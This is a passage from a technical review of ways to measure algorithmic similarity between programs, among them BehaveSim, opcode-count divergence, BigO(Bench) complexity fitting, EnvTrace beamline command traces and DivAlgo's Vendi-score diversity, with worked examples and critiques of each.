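| **123** | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The bottom-right entry gives a cost of two edits. Dividing by 3, the length of the list, turns this into 0.67, and the similarity is 1 − 0.67/3, or about 0.78. (Two different orderings of three numbers are always exactly two edits apart, so one could argue for dividing by 2 instead. The similarity would then be 0.67.)

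With one entry per swap, the sequences are identical and the similarity is 1.

The similarity also depends on the input. On [1, 3, 2], insertion sort changes nothing in its first pass, so its lists are 132, 132 and 123. Bubble sort finishes in its first pass, so its lists are 132, 123 and 123. The similarity is 1 because the alignment can match a repeated list without penalty. The average similarity over all six orderings of three numbers is 0.89 with one entry per pass and 1 with one entry per swap.

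Longer lists can separate the swap records. Starting from [4, 3, 2, 1], they differ in the fourth entry:

- Insertion sort: 4321, 3421, 3241, **2341**, 2314, 2134, 1234
- Bubble sort: 4321, 3421, 3241, **3214**, 2314, 2134, 1234

These two lists are three edits apart, so their similarity is 1 − 0.75/7, or 0.89. But the swap records differ for only six of the 24 orderings of four numbers, and the average similarity over all 24 is 0.96. A user who sets the cut-off for "same method" at 0.95 would conclude from this average that the programs match, but would conclude from the pass records of three-number lists that they don't.

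Wang, Singh and Su (2017), in *Dynamic Neural Program Embeddings for Program Repair*, used the same two algorithms to argue for recording values rather than the statements a program executes. On [8, 5, 1, 4, 3], both of their programs execute the same two list-changing statements eight times. A log of these statements cannot distinguish the programs on any list, because each swap corrects exactly one pair of numbers that is in the wrong order, so both programs need the same number of swaps. A log of the list after each change does distinguish them. On [8, 5, 1, 4, 3], the first four and last five of its 16 entries match, and the seven in between differ.

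One can also record which items a program compares. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) uses the order in which people compare objects to identify their sorting strategy. On [3, 2, 1], insertion sort and bubble sort make the same three comparisons: 3 with 2, 3 with 1, and 2 with 1. On [1, 2, 3], a simple bubble sort goes through the list a second time and makes one more comparison than insertion sort, although neither program swaps anything.

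### What a score below 1 means

A similarity of 1 means that the two sequences are the same on every problem tried, apart from repeated entries. Lower scores are harder to interpret because the scale depends on the task.

Suppose two programs plan a route through 50 cities, adding one city at a time. After three cities, routes with the same start can be at most two edits apart, but the formula divides by about 50, the largest distance between complete routes. The early steps therefore add almost nothing to the total difference. Even if the programs never chose the same city at the same step, their similarity would be at least about 0.5. This may be why a program that always moves to the nearest point and one that always moves to the farthest scored 0.70 in Zhang and Lu's tests. Two programs for finding shortest paths scored 0.00, so that task does not have this minimum.

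Scores can be negative under the printed formula. Suppose that solutions are numbers between 0 and 1, and that one program jumps straight from 0 to 1 while the other gets there in steps of 0.1. The alignment has to match each of the second program's 11 solutions with 0 or 1, and the distances add up to at least 2.5. The formula divides this total by the length of the shorter sequence, 2, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives −0.25. This can happen because an alignment always has at least as many pairs as the longer sequence has entries, but the formula divides by the shorter length. All the scores in the paper lie between 0 and 1, but a user who compares fast and slow programs could get negative ones.

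Two sequences with a similarity of 1 can also differ in how similar they are to a third. Maruthachalam gives the example of (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The last two are at distance 0 because they differ only in how often they repeat each number. But (0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 1) and distance 2 from (0, 1, 1), which gives similarities of 0.67 and 0.33. Software that groups programs by their similarity to a third program could therefore separate two programs that BehaveSim scores as identical.

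Zhang and Lu tried three alternatives to dynamic time warping for comparing sequences, using eight programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Two of them ranked the pairs of programs much as dynamic time warping did. The third compares the direction of each move instead of the position reached, and it gave a different closest match for one of the eight programs.

### Thirty pairs of programs

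To test BehaveSim against other measures, Zhang and Lu put together 30 pairs of programs. A pair can be similar or different in its code, its behaviour and its output, which allows eight combinations. They used four:

| Type | Code | Behaviour | Output | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Different | Same | 3 | Matrix multiplication with two loops exchanged |
| 2 | Similar | Different | Different | 3 | Moving to the nearest or the farthest point |
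| 3 | Different | Same | Same | 6 | Bubble sort with a loop or with recursion |
| 4 | Different | Different | Same | 18 | Quicksort and bubble sort |

The table below shows average scores for some of the measures. BLEU counts the short runs of words and symbols that two texts share. CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and similar texts should get similar lists.

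| What the measure compares | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code, with BLEU | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax trees | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Code, with CodeBLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Code, with Jina embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Variable traces, with BLEU | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Variable traces, with Jina embeddings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
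| Partial solutions, with BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A good measure of method should give high scores to rewrites of the same method (Type 3) and low scores to everything else. Comparing outputs gives a perfect 1.00 to the 21 pairs in Types 1 and 4, even though the two programs in each pair behave differently. Measures that compare code give their highest scores to Types 1 and 2, where a small edit changes the behaviour. BehaveSim is the only measure in the study that scores Type 3 above all the other types.

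BehaveSim succeeded, but the test favoured it. The researchers chose pairs whose code is misleading, so measures based on code were bound to do badly. The results show that programs with similar code can behave differently, but not how often this happens among ordinary programs.

The test of rewrites was also easy, because none of the six pairs used the same method with slightly different partial solutions, as two quicksort programs would if one divided the list around its first element and the other around its last. All six scored 1.00, meaning their partial solutions matched at every step. On these 30 pairs, any cut-off between 0.90 and 1 separates same from different behaviour. The highest-scoring pair with different behaviour, at 0.90, was two bin-packing programs whose settings differ only slightly. The two quicksort programs could easily score below 0.90.

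Long sequences take time to compare, so Zhang and Lu also tried shortening them. Removing the last 10% or 20% changed the averages by no more than 0.02. Removing half raised the score for Type 4 from 0.46 to 0.64, and the heaviest thinning they tried raised it to 0.74, so different algorithms began to look alike. Removing the end also discards the final answers, so two programs could score 1 even if their outputs differ.

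### Why the variable traces did poorly

A variable trace contains more information than a list of partial solutions, and Zhang and Lu attribute its poor results as a guide to method to that extra information. A program may update counters and temporary values hundreds of times for each change to the solution, and these updates can hide the steps that matter.

How the researchers compared the traces was probably just as important. They recorded them with PySnooper, a Python debugging tool that logs the time, the line number, the source code of each line, and the names and values of the variables. They then compared the logs as text. This was partly another comparison of code, because two programs with nearly the same code produce nearly the same log whatever happens to the values, while a recursive program and a loop produce different logs even if they build the same solutions.

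BehaveSim differs from these baselines both in what it records and in how it compares the records, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. A fairer test would align the variables' values and ignore their names. Wang and colleagues had already done this with dynamic time warping, to match variables with different names across student programs. The poor scores are good evidence against comparing debugging logs as text, but they are little evidence about execution traces in general.

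### Which differences count as behaviour

Two of the three Type 1 pairs are programs that search a tree, with one program visiting the left branch first and the other the right. The pairs scored 0.69 and 0.68, which the researchers count as correct because the programs visit the nodes in a different order. But most people would call these the same algorithm, since flipping the tree would make each program do what the other did before.

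The remaining Type 1 pair multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers). Each entry of the result is a separate sum. One program computes the entries row by row and the other column by column, and their similarity is only 0.32. Two pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.78 and 0.79. By this measure, swapping two loops is a bigger change than replacing one sorting algorithm with another. The order of the loops can affect speed, so an engineer might care about it, but treating the two orders as different methods would inflate the count.

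BehaveSim can also miss differences that people care about. Recursive traversal, traversal with an explicit stack and Morris traversal all add a tree's values to the output list in the same order. If the partial solution is the list so far, every pair has a similarity of 1 on every tree, although Morris traversal needs much less memory. Zhang and Lu regard recursive and stack-based versions of a search as the same algorithm, but the study of prompts counted them as separate families. Whether two versions should count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

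Sorting is a similar case. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number by looking through all of them. Another program could use a heap, a data structure that finds the smallest number quickly. If we record only the finished part of the list, both programs produce the same sequence, such as [1], [1, 2], [1, 2, 3]. Their similarity is therefore 1 for every input, but on a million numbers selection sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and the heap version makes tens of millions. Recording the whole list, including the unsorted part, could distinguish them.

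Some programs have no partial solutions to record. The formula for the sum from 1 to n gives the answer in one step, and Zhang and Lu exclude such programs from the method's scope. Other programs have partial solutions that differ in form. Bubble sort always holds one complete list, while a merge sort that creates new lists holds many short ones. To compare the two, someone has to decide how to combine the short lists into a single partial solution, and that choice affects the score.

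The 30 pairs also leave out programs with similar behaviour and different outputs, which the paper considers impossible. They are impossible if "similar" means a score of exactly 1 on complete sequences, because the alignment always matches the final answers with each other, but such programs can score just below 1. For n = 10, the summation loop that stops early has the same running totals as the correct loop until the last addition. If we divide distances by 55, the correct answer, the two loops have a similarity of 0.98. The two bin-packing programs that scored 0.90 in the paper also have different outputs. Without such cases, the test can't show how BehaveSim scores a correct method with a small mistake.

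### Using the score to search for algorithms

Zhang and Lu propose using BehaveSim mainly to keep an automated search from producing the same idea repeatedly. They added BehaveSim to two existing search systems.

FunSearch divides its programs into groups called islands. It shows a language model two programs from one island and asks for a better one, which joins the same island. In the modified version, the new program joins the island whose programs have partial-solution sequences most similar, on average, to its own. This version's prompt can also combine programs from two islands.

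EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) keeps a single population of programs and uses a language model to vary them. The modified version favors programs that perform well and have low similarity to the best program so far.

The researchers tried both systems on three tasks, with GPT-5-Nano as the language model. One task is to build a large set of vectors that satisfy certain rules. Another is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The third is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The table shows the best program from each search, as the average and standard deviation of three runs:

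| Search | Vector set: gap to best known | Round trip: gap to best known | Circles: sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 5.84% ± 0.55 | 25.22% ± 0.56 | 2.6259 ± 0.0051 |
| FunSearch with BehaveSim | 5.24% ± 1.05 | 17.37% ± 0.23 | 2.6293 ± 0.0026 |
| EoH | 5.99% ± 0.20 | 18.86% ± 0.20 | 2.5724 ± 0.0482 |
| EoH with BehaveSim | 5.33% ± 0.85 | 16.55% ± 2.80 | 2.6263 ± 0.0054 |

Smaller gaps and larger sums of radii are better. FunSearch's improvement on the round trips is far too large to be chance. The other five differences are roughly as large as the variation between runs or somewhat smaller, and three runs are too few to be confident about any of them separately. But all six comparisons favour BehaveSim, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the changes made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss. The modified systems are therefore probably better, though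 by an uncertain amount on most tasks.

It is less clear that comparing partial solutions caused the improvement. The new FunSearch also starts from 100 programs sorted into islands and mixes programs from different islands in its prompts. On the vector task, results were better with more mixing and worse without the initial sorting. The researchers did not replace BehaveSim with another measure, such as syntax-tree similarity, while keeping everything else the same, so perhaps any reasonable way of sorting programs into islands would have worked nearly as well.

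Zhang and Lu also report that programs within an island became more alike and that islands became more different from each other. They measure the variety within an island by averaging 1 − BehaveSim over all pairs of programs. This resembles the average pairwise distance used for effective semantic diversity, but it compares partial solutions instead of outputs, so ten different sorting algorithms would no longer score 0. However, these changes are weak evidence that the search improved, because the system uses BehaveSim to assign programs to islands.

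Other researchers pursue variety without comparing partial solutions. *CDEoH* (2026) has a language model read each candidate and assign it to a category, such as greedy or brute-force. *Directing to Diversify* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that similarity measures affect only which programs a search keeps or groups together, not what the model writes next. Its system instead asks the model to enrich, simplify or refine an idea.

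BehaveSim may be more useful for finding out what a search has produced. Zhang and Lu took 30 programs from one of their round-trip searches and grouped them once by BehaveSim and once by CodeBLEU. Two programs that CodeBLEU placed far apart behaved alike, both going to the nearest unvisited city. One was supposed to account for how each choice would affect later ones, but a bug set that part of its calculation to zero. The other used several factors but gave distance so much weight that the rest hardly mattered.

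Someone reading the code could easily have taken these for two different, sophisticated methods. Still, the match holds only for the maps compared. The program with the bug always considers only distance, but the other could choose differently on a map where several cities are almost equally close.

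## Comparing instruction counts and device commands

A program like the formula has no partial solutions to compare, but every program executes instructions, which can be counted. Rajput, Bonkoungou and colleagues (2025) do this for Python in *Dynamic Stability of LLM-Generated Code* to find out how much a language model's correct programs for the same problem differ.

Python translates a program into bytecode before running it. Each bytecode instruction has an *opcode*, the kind of operation it performs, such as comparing two values or fetching the next item for a loop. Rajput and colleagues count opcodes in two ways. The static count includes each instruction in the bytecode once, even if it is inside a loop. The dynamic count includes an instruction each time it runs, which is a thousand times if it runs on every pass of a thousand-pass loop.

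### Two ways to remove duplicates

Their main example is removing duplicates from a list of customer records. These are Python versions of their two algorithms:

```
def with_set(records):
    seen, unique = set(), []
    for r in records:
        if r not in seen:
            seen.add(r)
            unique.append(r)
    return unique

def nested(records):
    unique = []
    for r in records:
        is_new = True
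        for u in unique:
            if r == u:
                is_new = False
                break
        if is_new:
            unique.append(r)
    return unique
```

The first program stores the records it has seen in a set, which Python can search in about the same time however large it is. The second compares each record with the unique records found so far. Both turn [A, B, A, C, B, D] into [A, B, C, D]. Here is how often each program executes four kinds of instruction in its loops on that list:

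| Instruction | Set: count | Set: share | Nested loops: count | Nested loops: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the next item | 7 | 33% | 20 | 61% |
| Look for an item in a collection | 6 | 29% | 0 | 0% |
| Compare two values | 0 | 0% | 9 | 27% |
| Call a method | 8 | 38% | 4 | 12% |

(Each loop makes one extra fetch to find out that no items are left, unless it stops early.)

Rajput and colleagues compare the shares with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If a and b are the two programs' lists of shares and m is their average, the divergence is

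$$\mathrm{JSD}(a,b) = \frac12\sum_i a_i\log_2\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i b_i\log_2\frac{b_i}{m_i}$$

Terms with a share of 0 count as 0. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the programs have no kind of instruction in common. For the table above, it is 0.36. A full count would probably give a lower figure, because both programs also execute many instructions that load and store variables.

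Some instructions take longer than others, so the researchers also calculate a second set of shares with cost weights. If c_i is the count for opcode i and w_i is its weight, the weighted share is

$$\frac{w_i c_i}{\sum_j w_j c_j}$$

Discarding a value has a weight of 1, building a list 10, and multiplying matrices 100. They chose these weights by rule of thumb.

The paper's static score for a set of programs, Static Canonical Trace Divergence, combines the average divergence over all pairs calculated with plain shares and the same average calculated with weighted shares. The experiments count the two averages equally, though the formula allows other balances. The dynamic score, Dynamic Canonical Trace Divergence, is the same calculation with counts from actual runs, averaged over the tests.

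### Results for eleven models

Rajput and colleagues tested 11 models on two collections of contest problems, CodeContests and the 311-problem time test set of BigO(Bench). Each model wrote five programs per problem. The main results cover only problems on which all five programs passed the public tests. These are some of the average scores at a temperature of 0.7, as percentages of the maximum:

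| Model | BigO(Bench): pass@1 | Static | Dynamic | CodeContests: pass@1 | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 4.05% | 0.91% | 0.17 | 1.88% | 0.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.81 | 3.34% | 1.38% | 0.23 | 4.07% | 1.01% |
| o4-mini | 0.72 | 5.05% | 1.13% | 0.11 | 2.44% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.41 | 2.66% | 0.57% | 0.05 | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 7.17% | 0.29% | 0.01 | 7.58% | 22.25% |

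Mistral-7B's 22.25% must come from very few problems, since only about 1% of its CodeContests programs passed.

The researchers conclude that correct programs vary significantly in their algorithms, but the averages are weak evidence for this. Rewriting the summation loop with `while` instead of `for` adds instructions that increase the counter and compare it with n. On a long run, those instructions alone produce a divergence of roughly 0.3 in plain shares, or 30%. Contest programs are longer, so one rewritten loop would matter less, but a dynamic score of 1% suggests that most sets of five contained near-copies. The outlier problems, with static scores around 20% and dynamic scores of 10% to 15%, are more interesting, but somebody would have to read those programs to find out whether their methods differed.

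Rajput and colleagues also calculate a variance-based version of each score. They prove that it cannot exceed 100%, but their results table gives Llama-3.1-8B a static score of 185.91% on CodeContests. The calculation or the table must contain an error, so the variance-based figures do not reliably support the others.

The static and dynamic scores correlated only weakly to moderately with measures of code similarity. For GPT-4o on BigO(Bench), the correlation with CodeBLEU was 0.49 for static similarity (1 minus the static score) and 0.28 for dynamic similarity. The dynamic score therefore reflects differences that CodeBLEU mostly doesn't measure, which could be due to method, coding style or chance.

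### Dividing the static score by the dynamic score

The researchers divide one score by the other to get what they call the Behavioral Expression Factor. Their introduction describes the ratio both ways round, but the formula is

$$\mathrm{BEF} = \frac{\text{static score}}{\text{dynamic score}}$$

A large value means that the programs contain different instructions but execute similar ones, for instance when they differ mainly in code that the tests never reach. A value below 1 means that similar code runs differently, as when two programs differ by one early exit from a loop.

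The average of this ratio is hard to interpret because the ratio becomes very large whenever the dynamic score is close to 0. GPT-4o and o4-mini have similar scores on BigO(Bench), and for each model the average static score is about 4.5 times the average dynamic score. But the average of the ratios for individual problems is 78 for GPT-4o and 606 for o4-mini. A few problems with almost identical runs could account for the whole difference. If the runs are exactly identical, the software divides by 0.000000001 to avoid dividing by zero, so a static score of 0.04 gives a ratio of 40 million.

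### The effect of temperature

Raising the temperature moderately improved pass@1 for nearly all the models, but it also raised both divergence scores. Rajput and colleagues call this the "penalty of instability".

The rise in divergence is expected, because more randomness makes a model's programs differ more, whether or not any of them is worse. Five copies of the nested-loop program would have a perfect score of 0, and replacing one with the faster program would make the score worse. The scores measure how predictable a model is, which matters for planning computing costs, but a low score doesn't guarantee efficient code.

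The sample also changes with temperature, because it includes only problems for which all five programs pass. Above about 1.2, GPT-3.5 often had no such problems left, so the researchers used sets in which only some programs passed. That switch could account for part of the rise at high temperatures.

### What the shares leave out

Shares don't depend on how long a program runs. The nested loops make about 500 times as many comparisons as the set version makes lookups on a list of 1,000 different records, and about 500,000 times as many on a list of a million. Yet the divergence for the four instructions in the table is about 0.66 in both cases.

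Two runs of very different length can have almost the same instruction shares. Suppose two programs check whether 1,000,003 is prime by trial division. The first tries every number up to 1,000,002, while the second stops at 1,000, just below the square root. Each pass of the loop executes the same instructions in both programs, so the divergence is close to 0, even though the first program does about a thousand times as much work.

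Shares also don't reflect the order in which instructions run. A recursive program that lists a tree's left branch, then the node, then the right branch executes the same instructions as one that lists the node first. Their divergence is 0 on every tree, even though their outputs differ. Rajput and colleagues compare only programs that pass the tests, so they would normally exclude one of these two. But two correct programs can also do the same operations in a different order.

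The most serious problem is that a single instruction can do a lot of work that the count leaves out. If a program calls Python's built-in `sorted`, the count includes the call but none of the comparisons that the sort makes. In the deduplication example, if somebody changes `with_set` so that `seen` is a list instead of a set, and replaces `seen.add(r)` with `seen.append(r)`, each pass of the loop still executes the same sequence of opcodes, because Python uses the same opcode to search a list as to search a set. On long lists the divergence approaches 0. But Python searches a list by checking its items one by one, so the changed program does the same quadratic amount of work as the nested loops. The cost weights don't help, because an instruction has the same weight however much data it handles.

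The score would therefore treat a fast and a slow way of removing duplicates as the same, but a `for` loop and a `while` loop that add the same numbers in the same order would look quite different.

### How running time grows

Measuring how running time grows distinguishes the set from the list. When the number of different records doubles, the time roughly doubles for the set and roughly quadruples for the list. Unlike a stress test, which uses one demanding input, this measurement involves timing inputs of many sizes and looking for a pattern.

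Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, built software to do this for Python programs:

1. Take a program and an example input.
2. Make the input larger in several ways, such as repeating it or adding random values.
3. Run the program on each version and measure its time and memory use.
4. Fit the measurements to a list of growth functions, such as constant, n, n log n and n².
5. Choose the function that fits best, with a slight preference for simpler ones, and combine the results from the different ways of enlarging the input.

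The software labelled 1,190,250 human-written solutions to 3,105 contest problems. Its label agreed with a person's for 84% of a sample of 125 programs from the time test set. For memory growth, the figure was 82%.

The labels are estimates from a limited number of runs. Some growth functions are hard to tell apart because log n changes slowly. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, a linear running time grows by a factor of 1,000 and an n log n time by a factor of 2,000. Running time can also depend on a list's order as well as its length, so Chambon and colleagues aim for the worst case their inputs can produce.

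A difference in growth is good evidence that two programs do different things, but the difference may be trivial. Chambon and colleagues point out that adding an unnecessary sort to a linear program turns it into an n log n program. Few people would call the result a new method. Chambon and colleagues also asked language models for programs with a specified growth rate. Models that reason before answering tended to return the fastest solution even when the request was for a slower one, which they could often have produced by adding a pointless sort or loop.

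Equal growth is weaker evidence that two methods are the same. Bubble sort and selection sort both take quadratic time, and all three ways of listing a tree can take linear time. Chambon and colleagues also record the coefficient of each fitted curve, which shows how much faster one quadratic program is than another. But a faster computer also changes the coefficient, and two different methods can have similar coefficients.

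Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness isn’t Efficiency*, compare how memory use changes during a run. In one example, two programs find the largest number in every stretch of k consecutive numbers in a list of n. One program first copies every stretch, so its memory use grows with n × k. The other goes through the list once and, apart from its output, stores only the positions that could still hold a stretch's largest number, at most k at a time.

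For each program, they record the highest memory use so far at each step and divide it by the final peak. They align the two curves with dynamic time warping, which BehaveSim uses for partial-solution sequences, and average the gap between aligned points. Averaging over the aligned pairs keeps the score between 0 and 1, whereas BehaveSim's can be negative. However, dividing by the peak removes the amount of memory from the comparison. Two programs score 0 if their memory use rises in the same pattern, even if one needs a hundred times as much memory as the other.

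### Commands to an X-ray instrument

When a program controls equipment, the order of its commands is part of the result. At a synchrotron, a large machine that produces very intense X-rays, scientists use the X-rays to study samples at stations called beamlines. A beamline program moves the sample, heats it and triggers the detector. If the program measures before moving the sample instead of after, the equipment ends up in the same state, but the data come from the wrong spot.

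van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *EnvTrace*, evaluate such programs in a simulator of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The simulator runs a reference program and a model's program, and logs every change to a motor, the heating stage or the detector. Each entry has the name of the setting, its new value and the time.

This trace does not show how a program calculated its commands. A `for` loop, a `while` loop and a stored list of positions can all produce the same trace. EnvTrace is therefore close to an output-equality check on a timed list of commands, except that it gives partial credit.

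The software aligns the two lists, much as a tool for comparing documents lines up two drafts. The match rate M is the number of aligned entries with the same name and value, divided by the length of the whole alignment, which includes missing and extra commands. T is a score for timing and H a score for temperature. The full score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0.6M + 0.2T + 0.2H & \text{if the task involves temperature} \\ 0.8M + 0.2T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

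The timing score uses only the matched commands. It gives 40% of the weight to whether the two programs keep a steady pace relative to each other, measured by the R² of a straight line fitted to their timestamps. The slope of that line, the total duration and the gaps between commands count for 20% each. The temperature score is

$$H = 0.7\,e^{-\bar{g}/15} + 0.3\,e^{-g_{\text{end}}/15}$$

where ḡ is the average difference between the two temperature records in degrees Celsius, and g_end is the difference at the end.

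In one task, the program has to move a thin film by 5.8 and then align it. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the move correctly but called a function `aligned` that doesn't exist. Half the entries matched and the timing score was 1, so the program scored 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, although it never aligned the film.

Under a stricter measure, which van der Vleuten and colleagues call accuracy, a program passes only if every command matches and the timing and temperature stay within set limits. Even a copy of the reference can fail, because the simulator's timing varies slightly. When the researchers tested each reference program for the simple tasks against itself, only 89.4% passed.

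### Models and beamline scientists

The researchers tested 31 models and model variants on 116 simple tasks, most of them a single command or a few, and 20 complex ones with loops or conditions. On the simple tasks, the best commercial models scored above 99%. Two beamline scientists also wrote programs for the complex tasks and debugged them in the simulator. The table compares them with some of the models, and includes the code's CodeBLEU similarity to the reference:

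| Author of the program | Full score | Strict accuracy | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist 1 | 93.5% | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Scientist 2 | 84.6% | 40.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 90.7% | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 90.3% | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 88.6% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 81.6% | 31.7% | 49.9% |
| Athene-v2 | 58.1% | 5.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 49.5% | 10.0% | 49.9% |

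Athene-v2 scores higher than either scientist on CodeBLEU, although many of its programs did the wrong thing. Both scientists have a much higher full score, so on these tasks the command trace is a better guide than CodeBLEU to whether a program does the right thing.

The strict measure rejected about half of the scientists' debugged programs. Van der Vleuten and colleagues attribute the imperfect scores mostly to ambiguous requests, so they distinguish a *mismatch*, which is a difference from the reference, from an error. After a series of measurements, for example, one scientist might return the sample to its starting position and another might leave it in place. By that reading, the 55% and 40% figures mainly show how often the strict measure rejects acceptable code.

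After reviewing traces with experts, the researchers suggest that a full score above 90% usually means a reliable program, 70% to 90% a largely correct one, and below 60% almost always a serious failure. They don't report how often the score agreed with experts who judged programs separately, so it is hard to know how accurate these bands are. The comparison with scientists involved two people and 20 tasks, which is too few to establish whether the best models were better or worse than a typical scientist.

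### When a valid program leaves a different trace

One request could be to measure a sample every 20°C while heating it to 200°C. Van der Vleuten and colleagues describe two valid ways to do this:

- Set the target to 200°C once, and measure each time the temperature passes a multiple of 20.
- Set the target to 20°C, wait, measure, set it to 40°C, and so on.

Both programs measure at the right temperatures, but the first sets one target and the second sets ten. The second may take longer because it waits at each step.

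Their first remedy gives timing and temperature less weight than the main commands, such as detector triggers. Suppose the first program is the reference, all the main commands match, and the second program takes 30% longer at an even pace. Its timing score would be 0.68. If both programs raise the temperature steadily from about 0°C to the same final value, the slower one would be about 23°C behind on average, and its temperature score would be 0.45. The weighted total would be 0.6 + 0.136 + 0.09, or about 0.83, whereas the strict measure would reject the second program.

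Lower weights also reduce the penalty for real mistakes. A program that sends every main command on time but heats the sample to a completely wrong temperature could score 0.8, nearly the same as the valid alternative.

The second remedy is to write several reference programs, compare the generated program with each, and keep the highest score. If both heating strategies were references, a program using either would get full marks. But somebody has to think of the strategies beforehand, as the teachers did for student programs, and a valid program that matches none of the references still loses marks. Each task in EnvTrace had fewer than five references.

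This happened in a task to measure a grid of 12 points. The reference program measures one column at a time and goes back to the start of each new column. GPT-5 wrote a zigzag scan, which reverses direction at the end of each row so that the motors travel less. The researchers consider it correct, but only 60% of the entries matched and it scored 0.654. Athene-v2 used a command for moving *by* a distance where it needed one for moving *to* a position, so it measured the wrong points, but it still scored 0.531. The valid scan's score was closer to that score, and to the 0.6 for the program that never aligned its film, than to a perfect score.

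GPT-5's program has a weakness that doesn't appear in the trace. It also moves by distances, and the printed code never goes to the first grid point, so it measured the right points only because the simulated sample was already there. From any other starting position, its whole grid would be in the wrong place, while the reference would still measure the right points. This is another example of the input gap, since one run tests only one starting position.

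Both scans would pass a comparison that checked only which points each program measured, regardless of order, and Athene-v2's would still fail. That comparison would suit a scientist who only wants a map of a stable sample. But if the sample changes during the scan, the order affects the data, and someone who asked for a column-by-column scan would be right to reject the zigzag.

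## Judging the method by reading the code

To find out which method a program uses, a programmer would usually read it rather than record a trace or write a reference program. But 50 programs for one problem make 1,225 pairs to compare, so researchers leave the work to language models or to simpler software that scores how similar two programs look.

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, used both to compare programs by 24 language models with programs that people had submitted to contests.

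### Choosing two different solutions

They began with a large collection of contest problems and kept 9,193 that had at least 20 correct C++ solutions. The average problem had 176. To find two solutions with different algorithms, they narrowed these down in four steps:

1. Measure how similar the solutions are in two ways. One compares *dependency graphs*, which link each statement to the statements whose results it uses or whose conditions decide whether it runs. The other compares embeddings.
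2. By each measure, pick solutions that are far apart. Start with the most central one and keep adding the one farthest from those already picked. This gives ten solutions from the graphs and six from the embeddings. Add five more at random.
3. Form the three least similar pairs, using no solution twice.
4. Have two language models read each pair and rate it as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. A third model breaks ties.

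The finished benchmark has 7,623 problems, each with two solutions that the judges considered different. Jangra and Muresan set aside 1,000 of these problems for testing.

The judges are told to treat recursive and iterative versions of the same computation as variations of one method, so they would probably not count recursive and stack-based tree traversal as different methods.

Another language model labelled each solution's paradigm (its general approach), techniques and data structures, from lists of 13, 64 and 22 labels. In one problem, the input is a text made of the letters v and o, in which two neighbouring v's stand for a w, and the task is to count the ways to pick out "wow" from left to right. The model labelled one solution "greedy" with running totals, and the other "dynamic programming", which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems. The first solution probably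 takes each o and multiplies the number of w's before it by the number after it, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for vvvovvv. The second probably goes through the text once, keeping count of every "w", "wo" and "wow" so far. These are different methods, but "greedy" is an odd label for the first, because a greedy program repeatedly takes the option that looks best and there is nothing to choose here.

The labels divide the 1,000 test pairs like this:

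| Difference between the two solutions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Different paradigms | 428 |
| Same paradigm, different techniques | 280 |
| Only the data structures differ | 212 |
| All labels the same | 80 |

The judges marked the last 80 pairs as different, even though every label matches. They may have been wrong about some of these pairs. For others, the labels may be too coarse, since two programs can both use dynamic programming but split the problem differently. The 212 pairs that differ only in data structure are also debatable. Such a change can matter a lot, as when a list replaces a set in the program that removes duplicates, but it is often a detail.

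### The Vendi score

To compare whole sets of programs, Jangra and Muresan use the *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022. The score is the effective number of distinct items in a set. For a set of n items, it ranges from 1, if all the items are identical, to n, if they have nothing in common.

The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every two items, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are zero or greater and add up to 1. They act like the shares of n completely different items, and the score is

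$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two programs with a similarity of 0.6, the matrix is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, so the score is exp(0.50), or about 1.65. A similarity of 1 would give a score of 1, and a similarity of 0 would give 2. If ten programs form groups of six, three and one, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 2.45.

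(The formula in *DivAlgo* leaves out the division by n. Without it, two identical programs would score 0.25, so this is probably a slip in the text rather than in the software.)

The score needs a similarity for every pair of programs that the same model wrote for the same problem. With 50 programs from each of 24 models for 1,000 problems, that could make 29 million pairs, too many for the judges to rate. Jangra and Muresan therefore trained an embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers, to reproduce the judges' ratings of 14,195 pairs. They measured the similarity of two programs by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

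### Models compared with people

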